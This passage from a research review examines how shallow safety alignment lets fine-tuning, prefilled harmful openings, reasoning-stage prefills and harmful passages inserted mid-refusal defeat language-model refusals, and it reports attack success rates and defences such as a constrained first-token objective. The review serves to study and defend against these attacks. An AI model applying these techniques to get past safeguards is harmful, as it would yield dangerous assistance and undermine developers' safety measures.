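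Once the harmful opening was in place, the original model's predictions were much closer to the fine-tuned model's. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning does roughly what a prefill does, except that the model supplies the opening itself. But this can't fully explain the results, because prefills of up to 160 tokens never got the original model above 57%, whereas six training steps got it to 87.9%. Part of the gap may exist because the prefills came from another model and were harder to continue. But the training examples also contained hundreds of later tokens of harmful text, and the model probably learned something from those too.

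### Why harmless examples can weaken refusal

Llama-2-7B-Chat also refused fewer harmful requests after training on either of two harmless tasks, summarising chat conversations (the SAMSum dataset) and turning questions into database queries. After ten gradient steps, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summarising task and 13.6% with the query task. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps.

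Qi and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why. The chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the examples in both datasets go straight to the summary or the query. The model therefore assigns a low probability to the first token of each example, which produces a large gradient. The resulting update discourages the opening pleasantry, but the same parameters also govern how the model begins a refusal.

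Their data include a good test of this, which they present as a technical check. They repeated the ordinary fine-tuning with a warm-up, in which the step size grows gradually over the first ten steps. The success rate after SAMSum was then 3.8% instead of 23.4%, averaged over repeated runs, and the model summarised just as well. So a few oversized early steps caused most of the damage. The result doesn't show that the first tokens were responsible, since a warm-up shrinks the updates from all tokens alike.

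The effect also varies widely between models. Google's Gemma 7B barely changed on the same tasks, with a success rate that stayed below 3%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on ordinary instructions and answers. Their average harm scores on AdvBench stayed between 1.00 and 1.13, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful assistance. The scores rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 when the researchers instead used harmless examples that trained the models to answer where they had tended to refuse. Wang and colleagues think the models learned a general shift from refusing to complying, which carried over to harmful requests. This explanation doesn't depend on token position, but it is consistent with the shallow account, because in a chat model that shift happens mostly in the opening of the response.

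*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for one of the same models. Training every parameter on only 100 ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the same 100 examples left the rates lower than before training, at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen. Wang and colleagues used LoRA in at least some of their experiments, which may explain much of the disagreement. But LoRA training on 5,000 examples still raised Llama's rate to 44.8%.

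The full training also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama's score fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen lost less than five points but most of its refusals, so refusal does seem to be more fragile than knowledge. Still, the training was more disruptive than the phrase "100 harmless examples" suggests.

Guo and colleagues attribute the collapse to the late layers of the network, which they think route the model's recognition of harm to a refusal. Their most direct evidence comes from copying activations between models at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final-layer activation of an aligned model into its fine-tuned version restored 96.9% of the difference in preference between refusing and complying. But the final-layer activation almost completely determines the scores for the next token, so copying it would restore most of the difference wherever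 in the network the damage had occurred.

Another of their experiments tests depth more directly. They gave two versions of Llama extra refusal training, fine-tuned both on the 100 harmless examples, and then started the answers with "I'm sorry". In the version with about 10,000 examples of extra refusal training, the apology lowered the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, so almost all the damage from fine-tuning was in the opening. In the version with only 256 examples, the rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the fine-tuning had damaged more than the opening words.

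### Holding the first five tokens in place

If fine-tuning removes refusals by changing the first few predictions, then a training method that protects those predictions should preserve the refusals. Qi and colleagues designed one. For each training example $(x, y)$, let

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

be the factor by which fine-tuning has made token $t$ of the example more likely than it was in the aligned model. The constrained objective minimises

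$$-\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta_t \log \rho_t\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in DPO and $\beta_t$ is a number that the developer sets for each position. Its gradient is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning with each token's contribution multiplied by a weight,

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Before training, $\rho_t = 1$, so every weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. If $\beta_t$ is small, $\rho_t^{\beta_t}$ and the weight both stay close to 1, so the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant. If $\beta_t$ is large, the weight falls towards zero as soon as the token becomes more likely than it was, and rises towards 2 if the token becomes less likely. The loss then approaches $2\max(-\log\rho_t,\, 0)$, which penalises only tokens that have become less likely than in the aligned model.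 If the data include every possible token at that position, this penalty is zero only if the fine-tuned model matches the aligned model exactly there.

The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for all later tokens. This table shows the weight that remains once a token has become 10 or 100 times more likely.

| Position | $\beta_t$ | Weight at the start | 10 times more likely | 100 times more likely |
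|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 2 to 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 6 onwards | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With this constraint and a warm-up, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The models could still learn new tasks. Llama scored 50.1 on summaries, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 98.5 on database queries, compared with 99.1. Its largest loss was on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, where it reached 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Llama had started at 25.5%, so the constraint reduced its gain by about a quarter. The constraint did not lower Gemma's GSM8K score.

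This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the first tokens matter causally, but the headline comparison varies both the constraint and the warm-up, since only the constrained runs had a warm-up. The researchers also tested the combinations. All figures are percentage success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the second row shows an attack that trains the model to obey unconditionally.

| Training data | Ordinary | Ordinary, warm-up | Constrained | Constrained, warm-up |
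|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedience | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| SAMSum | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

When the fine-tuning data is harmful, the constraint provides most of the protection. On SAMSum, the constraint has no effect by itself, and the warm-up alone provides almost all the protection. So the table supports the first-token explanation much better for harmful fine-tuning than for harmless fine-tuning.

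The constraint needs the warm-up, probably because the weights all equal 1 at the start, so the first full-sized step can make a harmful opening far more likely before the constraint has any effect. After that, a weight near zero only keeps training from raising the token's probability further. The weight never becomes negative, so the example that caused the jump can't lower that probability again.

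The cleanest evidence about position comes from a run with $\beta_t = 0.1$ everywhere, which differs from the main setting only in the first five tokens. Training on harmful examples in that run raised the success rate to 86.2%. With $\beta_t = 2$ everywhere, the rate was 0.5%, but the model could no longer learn, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1%. A useful control would have constrained five later tokens strongly and left the first five free. If harmful training still removed refusals, that would show that the position of the protected tokens matters, not just their number.

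### Later tests on newer models

Two groups have since used the constrained objective as a baseline for their own defences. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) fine-tuned four models on 5,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest from GSM8K, and measured the attack success rate on several sets of requests. These are the results for HarmBench, on which the models did worst.

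| Model | Success rate, ordinary (%) | Success rate, constrained (%) | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K, ordinary (%) | GSM8K, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 80.0 | 56.6 | 81.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 78.5 | 73.4 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77.0 | 34.5 | 42.8 | 46.4 | 43.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.0 | 42.5 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 78.6 |

The constraint helped in every case, but always much less than in the original experiments. It also prevented Qwen from learning any mathematics. Results were better on another set of requests, StrongREJECT, where Qwen's compliance rate fell from 71.3% to 10.9%, although Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 61.3%.

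Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested the objective on Llama-3.1-8B under the name DeepAlign and found more protection. They usually trained on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Averaged over four tasks, the constrained models gave harmful answers to 25.1% of test questions, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. On one of these tasks, the rate rose from 21.5% to 33.3% as the harmful share of the data grew from 5% to 30%. The two groups used different requests, judges and amounts of harmful data, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither group came close to 4.6%. The original 100 harmful examples may have been an easier test. The outcome may also depend on the training schedule, given how much the warm-up mattered.

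These results are poor for a defence, but it is harder to tell what they mean for the hypothesis. The constraint only slows the change at the first tokens, so with enough harmful examples the opening may have shifted anyway. In that case, the failure would not be evidence against the importance of the opening. Deciding this would require measuring how far the predictions for the first tokens had moved in the models that failed.

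The method Lu and colleagues propose in its place offers some indirect support for the shallow account. It adds a penalty that keeps the final-layer activation at the end of a few harmful requests close to its value in the aligned model. With eight such requests, only 5.7% of answers were harmful. With only one, the rate on one task was about 6%. The activation at the end of a request predicts the first token of the answer, so the penalty in effect protects that token and does not constrain the rest of the answer. The researchers instead describe the final layer as a bottleneck that all harmful output must pass through. The penalty has an advantage over the constrained objective because it applies to harmful requests, whereas the objective applies only to the examples in the customer's data.

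Wang and colleagues protected particular words rather than particular positions in the answer. They identified 50 tokens, such as "I" and "cannot", that an aligned model favours more than its base model does when answering harmful requests, and held the model's preferences among these tokens steady throughout the answer. Combined with a correction for the influence of harmful text in the training data, this lowered the HarmBench rate on Qwen to 29.5% after the GSM8K run, without the loss in mathematics. Since refusal words occur mostly at the start of answers, the result doesn't show whether the words or their position matter more.

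### Would deeper alignment survive fine-tuning?

Another way to test the claim is to start from a model with deeper alignment and see whether fine-tuning still breaks it. Qi and colleagues did this with their version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on safety recovery examples. It was much more resistant than the original model to accidental damage, but only somewhat more resistant to deliberate attack. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, it was 55.2%. An attack that plants a hidden trigger phrase succeeded 80.0% of the time when the phrase was present, compared with 90.9% for the original.

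Even harmless training can undo deeper alignment. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a version of Gemma-2-9B with deeper alignment refused 90% of the time when given 100 tokens of harmful prefill. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training, it refused 10% of the time.

Shallowness helps explain why fine-tuning works so fast, but it isn't the only reason fine-tuning works. Harmful examples are harmful from beginning to end, so they also train directly against any tendency to return to refusing partway through a response. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible reasons why harmless data weakens safety, including the small share of parameters on which refusal depends, similarity between the new data and the original safety data, and elasticity, a tendency to revert towards pretraining. Any of these could operate alongside shallow alignment.

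Qi and colleagues write that their account does not hold "universally for all vulnerabilities". Attacks that disguise a request as programming code succeeded 82.5% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 53.5% of the time after recovery training, as one would expect if the model's safety training had never covered such requests. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) finds that fine-tuning attacks with harmless data typically act on the first several tokens, but that an attack can get past defences that protect only those tokens.

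The success of the constraint on Llama-2 does not show that safety lies only in the first five tokens. If a model refuses at the start, any change in how it would continue a harmful response goes unseen. The later tokens of the harmful examples kept most of their weight during constrained training, so the model may well have become more willing to continue harmful text while still refusing direct requests. Prefilling its response with a harmful opening would test this.

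## How often recent models still continue a harmful opening

Much of the evidence so far comes from small or old models, especially Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023. Developers have since had several years to train against prefilling attacks. The broadest test of whether they did is in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI. The paper tests prefills on 50 configurations of open-weight models from six developers. All of these models came out before February 2026, and newer ones have appeared since.

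### The FAR.AI measurements

The main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most of which concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers prepared five variants of 23 types of opening, for a total of 115 attempts. An open model that does not refuse requests wrote most of the openings.

Two other models judged the answers. One scored how much an answer would help someone do harm, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the other gave only a yes or no. An attempt counted as successful if the first judge gave a score of at least 4 and the second gave a yes. Neither judge received the opening, so only what the attacked model added could count.

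With $S(r,a,v) = 1$ if variant $v$ of type $a$ succeeds on request $r$, and 0 otherwise, the study reports two rates over the set $R$ of requests:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_v S(r,a,v), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

The first applies to an attacker who picks one type of opening and tries its five variants, and the second to an attacker who tries every opening.

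The most effective single type of attack succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7. The rate was above 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Qwen3-Next Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B when it skipped its reasoning stage. Only Qwen3-Next Thinking had a much lower rate, about 32%. When one success in the 115 attempts was enough to count a request as successful, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

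For three models, the researchers also tested copies whose weights had been edited to remove refusal. They tried each request five times on these copies without a prefill, the same number of times as with each type of opening.

| Model | Best single type of opening (%) | Refusal removed, no opening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 92.2 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90 | 91.6 |
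| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 32.4 | 78.2 |

For the first two models, a prefill obtained harmful answers to nearly as many requests as removing refusal did. They seem to have had very little resistance left once the opening was in place, as shallow alignment predicts. Qwen3-Next Thinking kept a good deal of resistance. 100% isn't always the right ceiling, since even the edited copy succeeded on only 78.2% of the requests, whether because some refusal survived the editing or because its answers weren't useful enough for the judges.

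Success rates don't measure how good the answers were. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare the most helpful prefilled answer to each request with the most helpful answer from the edited copy. GPT-5.2 chose the edited copy's answer in 85.8% of cases for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for the Thinking version, but the prefilled answer in 86.9% of cases for GPT-OSS. The prefilled models probably had an advantage because their best answer came from many more attempts, which makes the Qwen result more convincing and the GPT-OSS result less so. In the Qwen models, a prefill often produced an answer that passed the threshold but was less helpful than one the model could have written.

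### What 115 attempts can hide

Pooling attempts, like repeated sampling, can turn a small chance of success per attempt into a high overall success rate. With 115 independent attempts per request, a 1% chance per attempt produces at least one success for 69% of requests, and a 4% chance does so for 99%.

As a baseline, the researchers also put every request to every model 115 times without any prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, and most Llama 3 and Llama 4 models and the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also had high rates. For these models, an any-attempt rate near 100% with prefills is rather weak evidence that the prefills had an effect. Without prefills, DeepSeek-R1 may still have given harmful answers in far fewer than half of its attempts. If every request were equally likely to draw a harmful answer, 83% would correspond to a harmful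 answer in only about 1.5% of attempts. The true average must be somewhat higher because some requests draw harmful answers more easily than others.

Errors by the judges also accumulate across attempts. Suppose the two judges together wrongly judged one harmless answer in 200 to be harmful. Over 115 attempts, 44% of requests would appear to have produced harm even if none had. Struppek and colleagues inspected some answers by hand, found a small number of errors in both directions and concluded that the overall trends were sound. The strict rule also helps, since both judges have to make the same mistake. Still, the rate for a single type of opening is safer to rely on because it pools only five attempts.

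Another way to deal with the baseline is to subtract it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) builds its own prefills for ClearHarm from the same 23 types but measures

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x, \text{prefill}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

which isolates what the prefill adds. The choice can reverse a comparison between models. On the any-attempt rates, DeepSeek-R1 looks worse than Qwen3-Next Thinking, with nearly 100% against 75%. After subtraction, DeepSeek-R1 would score at most 17 points, because it started at 83%. Qwen3-Next Thinking refused far more consistently without a prefill, and if its baseline were 10%, for example, it would score 65. Someone who wants to know which model is more dangerous to release should look at the total. For the shallow alignment hypothesis the difference is more relevant, since a model that often answers without a prefill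 has little refusal for the prefill to get past.

The pooled rate also weakens the study's finding that larger models are no more robust. Within most families, the any-attempt rate was about the same at every size. But a model that complies in 4% of attempts and one that complies in 40% would both end up near 100% on this measure, so it could hide even a tenfold difference. The FAR.AI data are therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model safe against a persistent attacker, but weak evidence about whether size helps at all. Kwon's small study, which used one fixed opening and a single answer to each request, did find the prefill less effective on the larger models.

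In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, which were further from the ceiling, the larger versions were more vulnerable. Struppek and colleagues suggest that this may be due to the models' mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network process each token. GPT-OSS also uses that design, but its two sizes showed no such trend, so the design is at best part of the explanation.

### A friendly opening is often not enough

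The leading open-weight models now usually resist the textbook prefilling attack, in which someone starts the model's response with a few agreeable words and the model continues from there. Across six of these models, a generic offer to help succeeded for an average of 19.6% of requests, while an equally simple opening that also restated the request succeeded for 47.1%.

In both figures, a request counts as a success if any of five attempts succeeded. The average success rate of a single attempt is therefore between 4% and 20% for the generic opening and between 9% and 47% for the specific one, depending on whether the successes fell on the same requests or on different ones. One of the six models was DeepSeek-R1, which may have complied with some of the requests even without the opening.

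So a model can begin an answer in a way quite unlike a refusal and still usually not provide the harmful material. This should be rare if safety training had changed only the choice between "I cannot" and "Sure".

The difference between the two openings makes sense as a matter of probability. *One Word at a Time* (2026) proves that a prefill makes a harmful answer more likely whenever it fits the model's harmful answers better, on average, than its harmless ones. This is the odds calculation from the earlier example with "Sure" in general form. With $p$ for the opening and $H$ for the event that the answer is harmful,

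$$\frac{P(H \mid x, p)}{P(\text{not } H \mid x, p)} = \frac{P(H \mid x)}{P(\text{not } H \mid x)} \times \frac{P(p \mid x, H)}{P(p \mid x, \text{not } H)}$$

The last factor is the ratio of how often the opening begins harmful answers to how often it begins harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a request harmfully 1% of the time. If a generic offer to help begins 20% of its harmful answers and 2% of its harmless ones, the factor is 10, and the chance of a harmful answer rises to about 9% after that opening. If an opening that restates the request begins 10% of the harmful answers and 0.1% of the harmless ones, the factor is 100, and the chance rises to about 50%.

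A friendly opening sentence can lead to many harmless answers, such as general safety information or an offer to help with something related but legal. A model that has learned to give partial, safe help with harmful requests will sometimes begin this way, so its friendly openings reveal little about what follows. Few harmless answers, however, begin by announcing the harmful thing the user asked for.

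This describes what a model does after an opening, not how training produced that behavior. The formula holds for any model that predicts one token at a time, however deep its alignment. To find out whether safety training makes the generic opening fail, one would need to give the same opening to the corresponding base models. The two Qwen2.5 base models Kwon tested produced harmful content about two thirds of the time after "Sure, here is". If the base versions of the FAR.AI models behave similarly, training must have changed their predictions beyond the opening phrase, since the aligned models comply much less often. Struppek and colleagues did not report this comparison, or how far each model's predictions diverge from its base model's at each position.

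The two openings also differ in length, since restating a request takes extra words. The longer opening may have more influence just because of its length. Testing an opening as long as the restatement but on another topic would have separated the effect of length from that of content. Kwon found refusal much harder to restore after a long, specific opening than after a single agreeable word, but those experiments have the same limitation.

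The most effective type of opening averaged 73.7% across the same six models, so the 19.6% does not show that safety training has succeeded in general. The content of an opening now matters a great deal, and a test that uses one generic phrase can badly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

### When a model reasons before it answers

Reasoning models write their reasoning between special markers, then give a final answer. A prefill can go at the start of either. In their main test, Struppek and colleagues put it at the start of the reasoning.

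GPT-OSS-120B resisted this well. The attack succeeded for only 25% of the requests, even though one success in 115 attempts was enough to count. The model typically wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused in its final answer. When the researchers instead left the reasoning stage empty and put the opening in the final answer, the success rate was at least 99%.

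The weights and the requests were the same in both settings, so GPT-OSS evidently relies on its reasoning for much of its safety. But the settings differed both in whether the model reasoned and in which text the opening belonged to. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model that had reasoned freely and decided to refuse would also resist an opening in the final answer.

Skipping the reasoning to disable the protection also made GPT-OSS less capable. It normally solves 96.2% of the competition math problems in MATH-500. With an empty reasoning stage and a prefill, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the type of opening. This loss matters less to an attacker whose request needs only factual knowledge, as most of the harmful requests in the test did.

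Reasoning protects a model only if the model reaches its own assessment of the request. The researchers wrote an opening specifically for GPT-OSS that kept the reasoning stage but interfered with that assessment, and it succeeded for 92.2% of the requests. The *ShallowDefend* models were open to the same kind of interference. When a model's safety depends on a particular step, anyone who can write that step controls the outcome. This is the original weakness, moved from the first words of the answer to the assessment that comes before it.

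The two versions of Qwen3-Next show how much difference reasoning can make, although their training differed in other ways too. The best general opening succeeded for more than 90% of the requests on the Instruct version and for about 32% on the Thinking version. A tailored opening raised the Thinking version's rate to 54.8%, and ending the reasoning early as well raised it to 83.8%. Since the last two tests used the same opening and differed only in the amount of reasoning after it, the additional reasoning apparently allowed the model to abandon the harmful opening for nearly 30% of the requests.

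Reasoning does not in general protect models from harmful openings. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both reason at length, but the most effective single opening got each to comply more than 90% of the time.

When attacks succeeded on DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models, the harmful material typically appeared almost entirely in the reasoning, unlike in ordinary chat models, and the final answer was often a refusal. Struppek and colleagues count these cases as successful attacks. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, because anyone running it can read the reasoning, and the researchers found that the harmful parts were usually well organised. If a company hosted the same model and showed users only the final answer, many of these cases would be harmless.

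When a reasoning model writes hundreds of words of harmful text and then refuses, it has recovered very late, counting tokens from the start of its reasoning. But the refusal comes right after the marker that opens the final answer. If safety training acts mostly on the first tokens of an answer, the model may have a second chance to refuse at this marker. The late refusal would then be a result of shallow alignment, not evidence against it. Nobody has tested this directly, and the marker doesn't always help. In the poorly aligned reasoning models that Yin and colleagues studied, the internal signal for refusal dropped at that point.

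### The first word of the reasoning

Reasoning models may also weaken their own refusals without any prefill. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, September 2026), by a different group from the two Yang teams above, compared three models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, each with an ordinary chat model from the same family. The three models have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and derive from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

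They first found the attention heads that contribute most to refusal in the chat models, and used them to construct a refusal vector $v_\ell$ for each of the $L$ layers. The refusal reading at token $t$ is then

$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$. The vectors also work in the reasoning models. Pushing the activations of the Llama-based model along them lowered its rate of harmful answers on one test from 45% to 21%, and pushing the other way raised it to 75%.

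While the models processed a harmful request, the reading in the reasoning models partly followed that in the chat models. At the first token of the response, it stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. As a share of the average size of the readings around that point, the gap widened by 189% for the Llama-based pair, 100% for the larger Qwen pair and 20% for the smaller one. Yang and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse".

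The reasoning models nearly always began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they went on to refuse. Chat models tend to begin refusals with "I", as in "I'm sorry". The first-token readings therefore come from different words, and part of the gap may reflect the words themselves, as in Kwon's test with a fun fact.

Other details also weaken the idea that the drop causes the harmful answers:

- The Llama-based model, which had the largest drop, showed a noticeable drop on harmless requests too.
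- The smaller Qwen-based model had the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than the Llama-based one, at 49.2% against 37.4% on StrongREJECT.

Changing the first token and observing the rest of the response gives better evidence. The researchers made the models begin their reasoning with the word "Safety" or a short phrase about thinking of safety first. In a separate test, they let the model write its own first token but added the refusal vectors to the activations at that token. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on StrongREJECT.

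| Change at the start of the reasoning | Llama-based, 8B | Qwen-based, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 49.2 |
| "Safety" | 4.5 | 20.1 |
| Phrase of four tokens | 8.3 | 27.8 |
| Phrase of eight tokens | 10.5 | 24.6 |
| Refusal vectors added | 7.4 | 15.0 |

Starting the reasoning with "Safety" removed most of the harmful answers from the Llama-based model and more than half from the other. Here autoregressive consistency works in favour of safety, much as it did when a few words of apology made base Llama refuse in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. The result shows that the first token of the reasoning can have a large effect, but not that "Okay" is normally the cause of harmful answers. In the odds formula, "Okay" is nearly uninformative because it begins almost all the harmful and almost all the harmless answers, whereas "Safety" strongly favours the harmless ones. A control with an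 unusual first word unrelated to safety would show how much of the effect comes from merely breaking the model's routine.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the word with an artificial token. They froze the model and trained only the list of numbers that represents this token, using 1,000 examples of safe reasoning. The token reduced the rate of harmful answers to 2.2% for the Llama-based model and 4.8% for the Qwen-based one when placed directly before the reasoning. A token trained the same way but placed at the beginning of the prompt gave no protection, with rates of 41.9% and 64.9%.

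The researchers conclude that placing the safety signal at the start of the reasoning is critical. But the earlier position might fail simply because attention runs only backwards, so only a token after the request can be affected by it. The experiment may therefore show only that the safety signal has to come after the request, not that it has to be next to the first word of the reasoning.

The artificial token also raised error rates on XSTest, which mainly checks for needless refusals, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the Llama-based model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the Qwen-based one. Adversarial suffixes still succeeded against the Llama-based model 25.3% of the time, down from 62.0%. The researchers think such attacks interfere earlier, with the model's recognition of harm, and that a stronger start to the reasoning can't make up for this. None of their tests had an attacker write the opening,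 so the results don't show whether the token would protect against a prefill.

### Closed models

Outsiders can no longer prefill partial answers on the newest Claude models, so the available results cover invented conversations in which the model has already cooperated. Anthropic calls these full-turn prefills and considers partial prefills more powerful.

Anthropic measured Claude Opus 4.6's susceptibility to full-turn prefills as part of an automated audit. One model played the user, inserted harmful turns in Claude's voice and continued the conversation, and another model scored the result. The audit consisted of about 2,400 investigations per model, on many subjects besides prefills. Opus 4.6 was less vulnerable than other models by this measure. But the score is an average over investigations, so a few severe failures could produce the same score as many mild ones. It also isn't a success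 rate, so it can't be compared directly with the FAR.AI figures.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse. Sonnet 5 also wrote more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this on behaviour, but a model might recognise an invented conversation as a test and may then behave more cautiously than it would with a real attacker.

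A full-turn prefill is a poor test of shallow alignment. The invented turns may make cooperation more likely, but the model still writes its new answer from the first token, where safety training should be strongest if the hypothesis is right. A model could resist this attack well and still be unable to start refusing partway through an answer.

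## Failures that begin later in the answer, and rival explanations

Two groups of findings conflict with the simple hypothesis that safety training protects only the first few tokens of an answer. In some experiments, a model starts with a proper refusal but complies once a harmful passage interrupts it, so the weakness isn't confined to the start. In others, a model returns to its usual behaviour after someone else has written the opening, which suggests that training affects more than those first tokens.

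### A harmful passage inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues, who also proved the theorem about small gradients at late tokens, tested whether a refusal protects the rest of the answer. For each harmful request $x$ they had a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$. They cut the refusal off after a random number of tokens $i$, added the first $q$ tokens of the harmful answer, and let the model continue from

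$$x,\; r_1,\dots,r_i,\; h_1,\dots,h_q$$

With $i = 0$, this is an ordinary prefilling attack. With $i = 100$, the answer contains 100 tokens of refusal before the harmful passage starts.

These insertions succeeded more than 75% of the time on the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Longer passages generally worked better, but even ten harmful tokens could turn a refusal into compliance.

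The researchers also tried insertions on the two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat described earlier, one trained to refuse straight after the request and the other trained to refuse after a 50-token harmful opening. They added a third copy, trained to refuse after a 50-token harmful passage inside a refusal. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs, for harmful passages of different lengths.

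| What the copy practised | Where the harmful passage stood | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 75 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing straight away | At the start | 75.3 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Refusing straight away | Inside a refusal | 76.6 | 80.4 | 83.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovering from an opening | At the start | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Recovering from an opening | Inside a refusal | 18.4 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 34.3 |
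| Recovering inside a refusal | At the start | 6.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 21.2 |
| Recovering inside a refusal | Inside a refusal | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 |

For the copy with ordinary refusal training, starting with a refusal made no measurable difference. This is surprising because even base models seldom give a harmful answer after the words "I cannot". A longer refusal should make compliance even less likely, yet 25 harmful tokens seem to cancel its effect. One possible reason is that when a text has already switched from refusing to complying, its writer has changed course, so the earlier refusal is little help in predicting what comes next.

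The scoring may also account for part of the gap in the table between the first copy and the other two, because it only checked for typical refusal phrases. A model that resumed the refusal where it had broken off, for example by explaining why the request is dangerous, might use none of those phrases and would then count as having complied. The other two copies had learned to restart the refusal from its first word, and so to produce the phrases the scoring checked for.

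Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth doesn't fully describe the problem. But their result for ordinary training is consistent with the shallow alignment hypothesis. If safety training leaves the predictions at position 100 close to those of the base model, harmful text there should still draw the model into compliance. The result also shows that a model isn't necessarily safe once it has refused for a paragraph, which counts against any defence that protects only the opening words.

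The copy that practised recovering from harmful openings is more informative, because its training did reach beyond the first tokens. It prevented about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with 25-token inserted passages, and 60% of those with 100-token passages. Lyu and colleagues say that the ability to recover transfers poorly to insertions, which seems too negative given these results. But the copy did recover less often from harmful passages inside a refusal than from those at the start. The obvious explanation is that it had never practised recovering there. Depth could also explain the difference, because an inserted passage usually ends further into the answer than the 50 tokens used in training. The published rates are averages over random positions, so they can't be used to separate these explanations.

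At least on Llama-2, training with insertions inside refusals carried over to harmful openings better than training with openings carried over to insertions. Results for two other models were similar for insertions but less consistent for openings. With Llama-3.1-8B, insertions succeeded 18.3–35.3% of the time after training with openings and 1.9–10.4% after training with insertions. With Gemma-2-9B, the ranges were 13.2–24.8% and 0.3–6.6%, but harmful openings worked somewhat better after training with insertions (13.8–29.2%) than after training with openings (7.1–22.6%).

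For an attacker, insertion adds little. Anyone who can place text in the middle of an answer can also write its beginning.

### Is shallow safety a special case?

In *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, Park and Kim (2026) also find that a few tokens injected at any step can substantially change how safely a model behaves afterwards. They describe shallow safety as a special case of this broader vulnerability.

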